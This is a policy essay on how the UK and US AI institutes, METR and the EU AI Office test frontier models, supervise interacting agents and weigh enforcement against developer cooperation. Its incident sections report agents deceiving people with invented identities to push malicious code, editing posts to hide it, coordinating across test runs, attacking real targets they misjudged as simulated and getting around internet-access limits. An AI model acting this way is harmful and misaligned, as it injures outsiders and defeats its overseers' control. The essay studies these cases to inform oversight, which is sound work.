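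On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI reportedly had no early access to these models either (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to let US agencies test new models first.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior official said this was "because they're American companies". The White House wanted American systems secured before partners received the models. That is reasonable if a model is good at finding security holes. But British hospitals and banks have security holes too, and the longer AISI waited for a model, the less time it had to warn them before attackers could use the model.

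The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had since dropped the request, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The 17 days that Cavanaugh and Camilleri count match the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. Mythos 5.1 had been out for more than three weeks when the Politico story appeared, so AISI probably went without that model for at least 40 days. The reversal only allowed developers to share their models with AISI again, and they could still decline.

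### Models and companies outside the arrangements

Pre-release testing can miss models that a developer uses only internally. A developer may use a new model for months to write code and run experiments before selling it, and may never sell it. The incidents of summer 2026 arose at this stage. Voluntary agreements can cover such models, since CAISI has evaluated some that remained unreleased. But NIST has not published the agreements in full, and outsiders cannot tell whether a developer must disclose that such a model exists.

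AISI and CAISI have named no Chinese developers as testing partners, although Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. The institutes do not need permission to test a model that anyone can download, and they can remove its safeguards themselves. AISI has done such tests, and it assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI. But the institutes normally get an open-weight model at the same time as everyone else.

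These models are also catching up faster. In July 2026 AISI reported that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If testing finds a dangerous ability in a closed model in spring, a model with similar abilities may therefore be available to download by autumn.

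The agreements the institutes have announced are also all with companies that develop AI, so none would give an institute access to the records of the shop or the bank in the refund example.

### What Anthropic let METR see and publish

METR also depends on companies' consent, so it is a useful comparison. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees, but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

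In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. METR needed internal data for this estimate and could hardly have made it by testing one finished model. In September Anthropic had written that Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up the company's research was in line with current trends, and that METR's outside testing supported Anthropic's judgement that the risk was low. This does not necessarily conflict with METR's later estimate, since the trend itself may have become steeper.

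Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says in the report that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they could help rival developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

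Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Rivals would want to know how it speeds up its research, and faster rivals could add to the risk that METR was studying. But readers cannot check whether each redaction was necessary, and they have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

METR could not order changes, so it had to rely on persuasion and publicity, and Anthropic limited how much evidence METR could publish. A supervisor could order changes based on evidence that the public never sees, and it would decide for itself, within the law, what to publish. It might not have published more than METR did. Bank supervisors, for example, usually keep their inspection reports confidential.

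METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

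Companies have been more open on other subjects. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents used inside those companies might act without permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report points out. The speed of a company's research is probably more commercially sensitive, which may explain the difference. Two studies cannot establish a pattern, but they suggest that testers may be able to publish least where the evidence is most valuable to a company's rivals.

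### How much the record can prove

Successful tests are easier to learn about than refusals. When AISI finds a flaw and a developer fixes it, both have a reason to announce it, because it shows that the institute is useful and that the company takes safety seriously. Neither gains much from announcing that a test did not happen. The public learned of the gaps in September largely through the Financial Times and Politico. Jones reports that when journalists asked about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

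Some successes may also stay secret. A developer might fix a flaw that CAISI found in a classified test, and neither could describe it without helping attackers. The published cases may therefore understate both how much good the testing has done and how often developers have refused.

AISI's 30 models included open-source ones, which it could often obtain without any agreement, and CAISI's 40 evaluations included some of models that were already released. The totals don't include how many frontier models developers released over the same period or how many of those the institutes tested beforehand, so nobody can use them to calculate the share of releases that had a government test.

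It is also hard to know what would have happened without the institutes, because developers employ their own testers and hire private ones, who might have found some of the same flaws before launch. The institutes probably add most where they have knowledge that companies lack, such as classified information about weapons, but they are least able to publish the results of that work.

The record also lacks a comparison with compulsory access. The European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models only since August 2026, so there has been little time for results. If its AI Office demands access to a model that AISI also receives voluntarily, researchers could compare how early each body got access, how much the developer disclosed and which flaws each found. Differences between the two institutions would limit the comparison, but it would be better evidence than the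 published successes of voluntary testing alone.

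## What would supervising interacting AI agents require in skills, data and staff?

The records needed to understand how agents affect one another belong to shops, banks, websites and app makers, and interpreting them takes different skills from testing a model. Even a law that guaranteed early access to every frontier model would therefore leave an institute without most of what it would need to supervise an agent ecosystem.

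### Testing one model and watching many agents

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested whether the model would attack outsiders' systems during a hacking exercise. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the testers used a tool in which other language models imitate everything the agent deals with, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. They also switched off the filters that normally block attacks. Astra attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

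The testers chose the task, could follow what the model did and could rerun the scenario. A supervisor of agents in everyday use would have none of these advantages. Thousands of businesses would choose the tasks, each business would see only its own side of an exchange, and nobody could rerun an incident such as the late delivery of 50,000 pairs of shoes.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, from conflict, in which agents have opposing goals, and collusion, in which agents cooperate when they shouldn't. The duplicate refunds were miscoordination, because the shopper, the shop and the bank all wanted the customer to get her money back once. Two of the risk factors listed in the paper were also present. The payment agent could not see the pending refund (an information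 asymmetry), and each agent's response set off another (a destabilising dynamic).

A test of a single model can show whether it tends to collude on prices. Whether shoppers pay more also depends on how many rival shops use agents with the same tendency, which a supervisor could learn only by looking at the whole market.

### A thousand agents with the same flaw

Agents can also fail together without interacting. Suppose 1,000 refund agents work at different shops, and each has a 1% chance of mishandling any unfamiliar kind of request, such as a receipt in an odd format. If their errors are independent, about 10 agents on average will mishandle a new kind of request. The chance that more than 20 will is less than 1 in 500, and the chance that all 1,000 will is 1 in 10^2000.

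Now suppose that all 1,000 agents run on one model and share its blind spots. For each new kind of request, there is a 1% chance that every agent mishandles it and a 99% chance that none does. The average number of failures is still 10, and an evaluator who tests any one agent will still score it at 99%. But a payment company that could easily correct 10 bad refunds might have to stop trading if 1,000 shops made the same mistake in one afternoon. If the agents meet 100 unrelated new kinds of request in a year, the chance that they all fail together at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

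Real populations fall between these extremes, since companies give the same model different instructions and its answers vary from one run to the next. For *n* agents with error rate *p*, the variance of the number that fail at once is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*], where *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' errors. With 1,000 agents and a 1% error rate, the standard deviation is about 3 failures if there is no correlation and 99 if the agents always fail together. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises it about tenfold, from 3 to 32.

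An evaluator could measure this correlation by giving many deployed agents the same unfamiliar requests and recording which agents fail on the same ones. The evaluator would need access to the agents as businesses have set them up, as well as to the underlying models.

Buying from several developers may give less protection than it seems to. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed a failed AISI test in simulation. Anthropic's Mythos 5 often attacked people whom it had wrongly concluded were simulated, and models from other providers produced similar results. The study did not measure how often different models fail on the same input, so its results cannot be used to estimate *ρ*, but they give a supervisor reason not to assume that it is zero whenever the developers differ.

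### Who holds the records?

To trace a failure, a supervisor must first know whose agents took part. An agent identifier would work somewhat like a car's number plate. A website could detect that a visitor was an agent and record its identifier, and a register would link that identifier to the company or person responsible. In 2024 Alan Chan and other researchers proposed giving identifiers to individual running copies of an AI system. The model's name alone would not help much, because one model may be working for millions of people at once.

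Parts of a system for identifying AI agents already exist. EU trading rules require investment firms to report which algorithm decided to buy or sell. In October 2025 the card company Visa introduced a protocol that lets online shops recognise approved shopping agents by a cryptographic signature. But Visa built the protocol for payments, and a government supervisor has no automatic right to search a private company's register.

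A public register of every agent's activities would also let officials see what people buy, read and ask their doctors. As a compromise, a supervisor could require companies to keep the records linking agents to customers themselves and disclose them only in response to a legal demand. Number plates work similarly, because a passer-by can read the plate but needs a legal reason to learn the owner's name.

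Once the supervisor knows whose agents took part, it needs their logs. In the refund case, it would want to know when each agent acted, what instructions it had, which systems it contacted and what responses it got. The shop's log would show that a refund was on its way, and the bank's would show that a payment agent had found no refund after an hour. Neither log would look alarming alone, so the supervisor would have to align their timestamps and match the transactions. The EU's AI Act requires companies using high-risk AI to keep logs for at least six months, but this rule probably doesn't cover a shop's refund agent.

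A supervisor would learn from incident reports when to start investigating. The most detailed American guidance is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which CAISI helped to write. It lists ten voluntary practices for developers and testers, including retaining evidence and notifying the government. It defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident.

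The duplicate refunds would not fit either definition, because each agent followed its operator's instructions. The agencies also treat an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions as "instructed", so they do not count its obedience as the main cause of a control incident. That makes sense for a developer who wants to know whether its model misbehaved by itself. A supervisor of agents that read one another's messages would also want reports of results, such as a sudden rise in reversed payments, whether or not any agent had disobeyed.

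The supervisor would also need to know which businesses depend on the same suppliers. If 600 of the 1,000 refund agents had run on one model, each new kind of request would have had a 1% chance of making all 600 fail at once. The model's developer may not know how many agents run on it, because many businesses buy models through cloud companies or as part of someone else's software. EU financial supervisors have begun to solve a similar problem by making banks keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. Supervisors can combine the registers to find suppliers that many banks share, but retailers don't have to keep such registers.

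| Tool | What it would show in the refund case | Who holds the data today |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and registers | Which companies ran the three agents | Websites, payment companies and developers, each for its own accounts |
| Activity logs | When each agent claimed, granted or reclaimed money | The shop, the bank and the maker of the shopping app |
| Incident reports | That many customers were being refunded twice | Whichever company noticed |
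| Dependence maps | How many other businesses use the same models and payment services | Scattered among developers, cloud companies and their customers |
| Simulations and stress tests | How many late orders would exhaust the shop's cash | No one; the shop and the bank each know their own rules |

### Rehearsing a failure

A supervisor that only reads logs learns about a chain reaction after it has begun. Financial supervisors try to find some chain reactions earlier with stress tests, in which firms estimate how an imagined crisis would affect them. Most of these tests examine each bank's own losses, but in 2023 and 2024 the Bank of England ran one to examine how firms would affect each other. It asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms how they would respond to the same market shock. It then combined the answers and asked the firms to reconsider given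 what the others would do. The Bank found that some investors were counting on loans that the banks did not expect to make.

A similar exercise would have exposed the refund problem. Suppose the shop has £5 million in spare cash. Each late order costs it £160, because it refunds £80 and the bank reclaims another £80, so the cash runs out at 31,250 late orders. If the bank waits three days instead of an hour before reclaiming money, the refunds arrive first and each late order costs only £80. The shop can then pay for 50,000 late orders, which cost £4 million. Anyone with both companies' rules could do this arithmetic, but today neither company has a reason to ask for the other's.

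Supervising more complicated markets would require simulations in which real agents deal with one another. In November 2025 Microsoft's researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market they had tested with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The customer agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so a business gained more by answering quickly than by offering something better. A test of one agent's ability to compare two restaurant menus would probably have missed this.

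The results of such a simulation would go out of date whenever a developer replaced a model or a shop rewrote its agent's instructions. Simulated customers may also be more patient than real ones. A supervisor could use the simulations to decide which rules to look at first, but it would need evidence from real transactions before ordering a bank to change a rule.

### What AISI and CAISI already do on agents

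In 2025 the institutes' international network ran a joint exercise on how to test agents. AISI led the part on cybersecurity, and Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, so the models' scores were secondary. Agents are also central to AISI's tests of whether models can do their own AI research, copy themselves or evade human control.

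CAISI has done more on standards. In February 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, covering their security and how they work with one another. NIST also asked for comments on how an agent could prove its identity and what it has permission to do. Three months later, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents. NIST's bulletin about the workshop, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. A supervisor would have to settle these questions before it could say who must hand over a log.

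This work would give a supervisor a useful start on identifiers, incident reports and testing methods, but it does not involve monitoring deployed agents from many companies at once.

### What officials would have needed to see in summer 2026

An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows how hard agents can be to follow even with good records. The institute was testing seven models in 122 runs on a pair of simulated computer networks. It had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 of those runs, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

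In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing website. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

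Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. This created a correlation between runs that the testers had not planned for, so AISI's 122 runs were not independent trials, and the 10 bad ones cannot count as 10 separate pieces of evidence about how often models misbehave.

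The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's security team noticed them on the 28th, when general monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had the agents' transcripts but no system for checking them during the test. An alert when an agent opened an account on an outside website might have ended the incident up to three days earlier.

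A supervisor outside AISI would have needed both AISI's transcripts and GitHub's account records. GitHub could see the invented identities but could hardly have known they were part of a government test. The transcripts could show what the agent had done, but not everyone it had affected. A register of agents would have helped less, because an agent posing as a human programmer does not present an identifier. To catch such an agent, GitHub would have had to demand proof of identity from everyone, including the volunteers who write much of the world's free software.

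Reading the agent's reasoning would not have settled the matter either. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. When they asked it directly, it often said the same attack would harm real people. A supervisor would therefore have to judge an agent mainly by what it did and use its explanations as clues.

In a second case, investigators did not have the operator's logs. In late September the security firm Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours investigating reported activity by OpenAI agents that had targeted the Australian government and other organisations since March. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), which used only public data, concluded that the agents had probably been researching health and other statistics, possibly as part of a test, and had used outside services to get around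 the limits on their internet access. It also found that agents had got into staging environments (trial versions of websites) and had probed the sites of bodies including the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Mayo Clinic.

In June, one agent had posted on a public wiki asking for Australian prescription figures and ways to retrieve them. An administrator later deleted the page, but a copy survived. Other records had disappeared or were inaccessible, so the investigators could not rule out that agents had reached sensitive data. The firm sells such investigations and this is its own account, but only OpenAI and the affected websites could provide the missing information. A supervisor would have needed a quick way to make them preserve their logs, and an Australian supervisor would have needed help from the United States to make OpenAI comply.

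Narayan described to Parliament a case in which hundreds of agents coordinated for several days. Officials would have needed to see the messages between the agents, because each agent's final answer would not have revealed the coordination. Narayan also reported that some operators had set impossible tasks or misconfigured the test environment, so an investigator would need the instructions and settings as well as the agents' actions.

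These cases strongly support live monitoring, preserved logs and quick incident reports. They offer little support for registers or market-wide stress tests, because a handful of developers and testers ran the agents and could have stopped them directly. The argument for those tools depends on ecosystems that are still forming.

### The people and money

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to government supercomputers. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* announced another £120 million for AISI to spend on testing, research and technical standards, but did not specify over what period. Spread evenly over three years, the money would bring AISI's budget to about £106 million a year.

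AISI's £66 million is about $89 million at the rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts the £120 million to $161 million. CAISI has up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The House committee that approved a bill on the centre in June put off deciding whether to authorise a larger budget, Roll Call reported. If an expert costs $250,000 a year including pension, office and equipment, $10 million pays for 40 experts, with nothing left for computing.

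The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, had well over 1,000 staff in the mid-2020s, cost more than £300 million a year and supervised more than 1,000 firms. The firms pay for it through fees, so its income does not depend on annual government funding decisions. AISI's budget is about a fifth of that and is spent on studying a few dozen models.

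The comparison makes AISI look better staffed than it would be if its successor had to supervise everyone who uses agents. Britain has about 8,000 businesses with 250 or more employees. At the Prudential Regulation Authority's ratio of roughly one employee per firm, a supervisor would need about 8,000 people for these alone. The true number would be lower, because a bank is much harder to supervise than a shoe shop, but Parliament would be unlikely to pay for anything close to 8,000. The supervisor would have to concentrate on the services that many agents share, such as payment systems, large online marketplaces and the most widely used models, and rely on reports from most shops.

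Pay is a further difficulty. AISI's job advertisements have offered researchers up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service. Most American federal employees cannot earn more than about $200,000. Frontier developers often advertise two or three times as much for similar work, not counting shares. Public bodies can still attract people who want to serve the public or see inside several companies at once, but may struggle to keep them.

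A supervisor would need examiners and investigators as well as researchers. Examiners would visit a firm, compare its written controls with what its agents do, and notice when a manager's answer does not match the log. In the refund case, an examiner might have asked the bank why it had chosen one hour. Investigators would take over once something had gone wrong. They would have to preserve evidence in a form that a court would accept, which is more demanding than establishing what happened for a research paper.

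Enforcement lawyers would draft the order to the bank and defend it on appeal. An order to check for pending refunds before each reclaim would give the bank something definite to do, whereas an order to "make payment agents safe" would probably fail because nobody could tell whether the bank had obeyed it. The supervisor would also want network analysts, who study how failures spread through connected systems. It could hire people who already do this work in finance, epidemiology or electricity grids.

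The supervisor would not have to employ all these people itself. The Prudential Regulation Authority can require a bank to pay for a report by an outside expert, and an AI supervisor could have a similar power. It would still need enough of its own specialists to choose the expert, ask the right questions and recognise a poor report.

AI could read far more logs than any team of examiners. But AISI's *Technical primer* (December 2026) cautioned that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are "poorly understood". If the monitor runs on the same model as the agents, it may share the flaw that made them fail, and could then pass 1,000 mistaken refunds as normal. A supervisor could use another developer's model as the monitor, and have people check a random sample of the transactions it approves for some chance of catching flaws that both models share.

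## Would enforcement powers cost the institutes developers' cooperation?

Even a supervisory authority with thousands of staff would know less about a model than the engineers who built it. Developers voluntarily share some of that knowledge with AISI and CAISI because they want help finding flaws. But if officials could punish a developer for what testers found, it would have a reason to show the testers less.

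This argument against turning AISI into a regulator predates the incidents of 2026. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* was published in September 2024, when ministers were drafting an AI bill. It recommended making AISI independent by statute but warned that enforcement powers would undermine its position as a trusted technical body. Staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper, though they did not necessarily endorse every point.

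Under the paper's own plan, AISI would have reported publicly on whether companies complied, and ministers could have imposed penalties based on its evidence. Developers would therefore have had much the same reason to be wary of AISI as if it imposed the penalties itself.

### When does a developer volunteer?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that expert testing is worth *b* = 10 to a developer because testers find flaws before attackers do. If officials can use the findings against the developer, it also faces a penalty of *F* = 100 with probability *p*. The expected penalty is *pF*, so the developer invites the testers in only if *b* is greater than *pF*.

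The developer volunteers for testing at *p* = 0.05, when the expected penalty is 5, but keeps the testers out at *p* = 0.2, when the expected penalty is 20. In the second case, both sides are worse off than if officials had no power to punish, because the developer loses the testers' help and the officials learn nothing.

Suppose the law also punishes concealment. Officials discover it with probability *q* = 0.15 and impose a penalty of *C* = 100, so the expected penalty for hiding is 15. A developer that hides also loses the 10 that testing is worth. The developer discloses again, because 10 + 15 is more than 20.

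| Chance of a penalty for findings (*p*) | Chance of catching concealment (*q*) | Value of volunteering | Value of hiding | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 0 | Volunteers |
| 20% | 0 | 10 − 20 = −10 | 0 | Hides |
| 20% | 15% | 10 − 20 = −10 | −15 | Volunteers |

In general, the developer discloses if *b* + *qC* > *pF*. If *p* is 20%, officials need to catch only slightly more than one concealment in ten. If the penalty for concealment were 200, slightly more than one in twenty would be enough. Developers would have the least reason to disclose under a law that punished flaws heavily and gave officials no way to detect concealment.

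The EU's AI Act sets the same maximum fine for withholding information as for breaching a safety duty, so a developer's incentive to disclose depends largely on how likely the AI Office is to notice that something is missing. Before its enforcement powers began, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It has since launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An employee who knows about a hidden test result can increase the chance of detection more than another inspector could.

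The model treats disclosure as a yes-or-no decision. In practice, a developer can let testers in and still tell them very little.

### What an order cannot obtain

Suppose an engineer at a developer suspects that the software monitoring the company's own agents misses some of their actions when the agents split a task. If she knows someone at AISI who can only give advice, she might call that afternoon to ask whether other companies have seen the same thing.

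If AISI could fine a developer, an employee who noticed a possible fault would probably have to ask the legal department before telling AISI. The lawyers might wait until the company had confirmed the fault and worked out whether the law required a report. That could take weeks, and AISI would lose the early warning.

An official with legal powers could demand all records of monitoring failures. But he would have to suspect a problem before he knew to ask, and the company could truthfully reply that it had confirmed no failures. He could also demand access to the model, and the company would have to give him a working login, but he could hardly make it lend him its best engineer for a week to help design a better test.

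Officials can therefore use legal powers effectively to obtain things they can describe in advance, such as a model, a log or a test report. These powers are much less effective at getting developers to speak candidly, offer practical help or share doubts early. If developers stopped doing so, the institutes would be worse off even if the law guaranteed them access to every model.

### Persuasion with sanctions behind it

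Regulators in most established fields face a less stark choice between asking and ordering. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that persuasion works best when a regulator can escalate. They drew the regulator's options as a pyramid. At the wide base, where most cases should end, the regulator tries to persuade the firm. If that fails, it can move up to warnings, then fines, then criminal charges, and at the top it can take away the firm's licence.

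The regulator starts by assuming that the firm wants to comply. It moves up a level if the firm stalls, and back down if the firm then fixes the problem. Some managers follow rules because they think they should, and a regulator that begins with a fine may turn them into opponents. Others comply only when it is in their interest, and they will exploit a regulator that can only use persuasion.

The approach needs sanctions of varying severity. A regulator whose only sanction is a complete shutdown will rarely use it over a late report, and firms know this. AISI has only persuasion, the base of the enforcement pyramid. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic was very near the top, and it followed what officials described as a failed attempt at persuasion.

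The AI Office is now trying something close to the full pyramid. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and says its formal powers are for when dialogue is not enough. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, found the office's approach "very cooperative" until August 2026. On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the office sent its first formal requests for information.

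Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained that some developers did not receive a security request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Ayres and Braithwaite would recommend this approach, since it gives developers a practical reason to talk before officials require them to.

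After the summer's escapes became public, the Commission took a sterner tone. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By mid-October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called this the first test of the office's enforcement.

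Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office judged the documents insufficient. So the threat of fines had not stopped the two developers from volunteering information, though it had not made them volunteer enough. The requests to developers cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Some lawyers argue that the act's exemption for research and testing covers the incidents. If the developers adopt that argument, some questions that their engineers could have answered in an hour may go to court.

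Nobody outside the AI Office can yet tell whether developers' engineers have become more guarded since August. Other industries have had decades to learn whether enforcement powers reduce companies' cooperation.

### Pilots, crash investigators and banks

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

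The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes. Many did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA removes names from each report before sharing it. In most cases the FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it. If the FAA learns of an accidental violation in some other way, it will usually waive the penalty for a pilot who reported to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots with a recent violation.

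NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has since collected about two million reports. It is the best evidence that people will tell a neutral body things they would hide from an enforcer. But the FAA's enforcement powers also encourage reporting. A pilot who has strayed off course has a good reason to write to NASA that day, because the waiver she gets for reporting may stop the FAA from suspending her licence.

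The comparison with AI developers has limits. NASA hears from hundreds of thousands of pilots, controllers and mechanics, so removing a name usually hides who wrote the report. Fewer than a dozen companies build frontier models, and a detailed account of a flaw would often identify the company. Pilots also report their own mistakes, whereas an AI developer's report would have to pass through managers and lawyers. Because the reports are voluntary, NASA cannot use them to calculate how often a mistake happens.

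Accident investigators can compel cooperation, but the law limits how others may use their work. The US National Transportation Safety Board can enter a crash site, demand records and summon witnesses. It cannot fine an airline, and American law bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits for damages. The manufacturer's engineers usually take part in the investigation because they know the aircraft best.

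Even then, cooperation can be poor. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight. Two months later Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, told senators that Boeing had still not named the workers who dealt with such panels at its factory. Boeing supplied the names soon afterwards. The investigators had legal powers and still needed a public hearing to get a list of names, though a body with no powers might never have got it. That June Boeing shared details of the investigation with reporters without permission, and the board cut off its access to further information. Crashes are also hard to hide, which gives aviation investigators an advantage that AI investigators would lack.

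Bank supervision goes further by making candour a duty. British banks and insurers must deal openly with their supervisors and volunteer anything the supervisors would reasonably expect to know. In 2013 the regulator fined the insurer Prudential £30 million for not disclosing a plan to buy a large Asian rival. The regulator had learned of the plan from the press. In return, officials must keep what firms tell them secret and can be prosecuted for leaking confidential information.

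This arrangement gives supervisors a great deal of information, but they do not always act on it, and they can preserve a good relationship with a firm by asking too little of it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its staff had been too slow to escalate. Because the warnings were confidential, depositors could not press the bank to fix the problems either.

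Banks also have less choice than AI developers about whether to cooperate. A bank that shuts out its supervisor will lose its licence and therefore its business. No country licenses frontier developers in this way, so a duty of candour would need to be enforced by some other sanction.

### How developers have responded to European rules

The closest evidence on AI itself comes from the EU. In July 2025 independent experts finished a code of practice that general-purpose model developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list.

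Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Refusing did not exempt Meta from the act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers that don't sign must show compliance by other means, while those that do gain "increased trust". Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

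In the model, signing lowers both the chance and the size of a penalty. Most of the leading American developers signed a year before the Commission could fine them. This shows that binding rules need not end cooperation, but it is not evidence of goodwill, because the companies had a good commercial reason to sign.

Developers can also respond by delaying products or withholding them from a market. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the British research group GovAI, examined 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Using US releases as the baseline, the researchers found that developers had delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share, about 26% of its releases in the EU.

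Data protection law was the main cause of the delays, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. But the study ended before enforcement began, and the act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the study period, so it cannot show how developers respond to the Commission's powers.

The difference between the EU and Britain is more informative because their data protection laws are broadly similar, so the text of the law is unlikely to explain why the EU had more delays. GovAI points to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. This somewhat supports the worry about enforcement powers, but a regulator could partly address it by explaining its rules sooner, without giving up the power to enforce them. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, wants policymakers to consider possible delays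 when they design AI rules, according to Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*.

Companies' motives are harder to establish than dates. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported in an earlier round of the dispute that many European policymakers suspected American companies of holding products back to make a political point, while the companies said they were being prudent. GovAI's data would not distinguish between these two motives.

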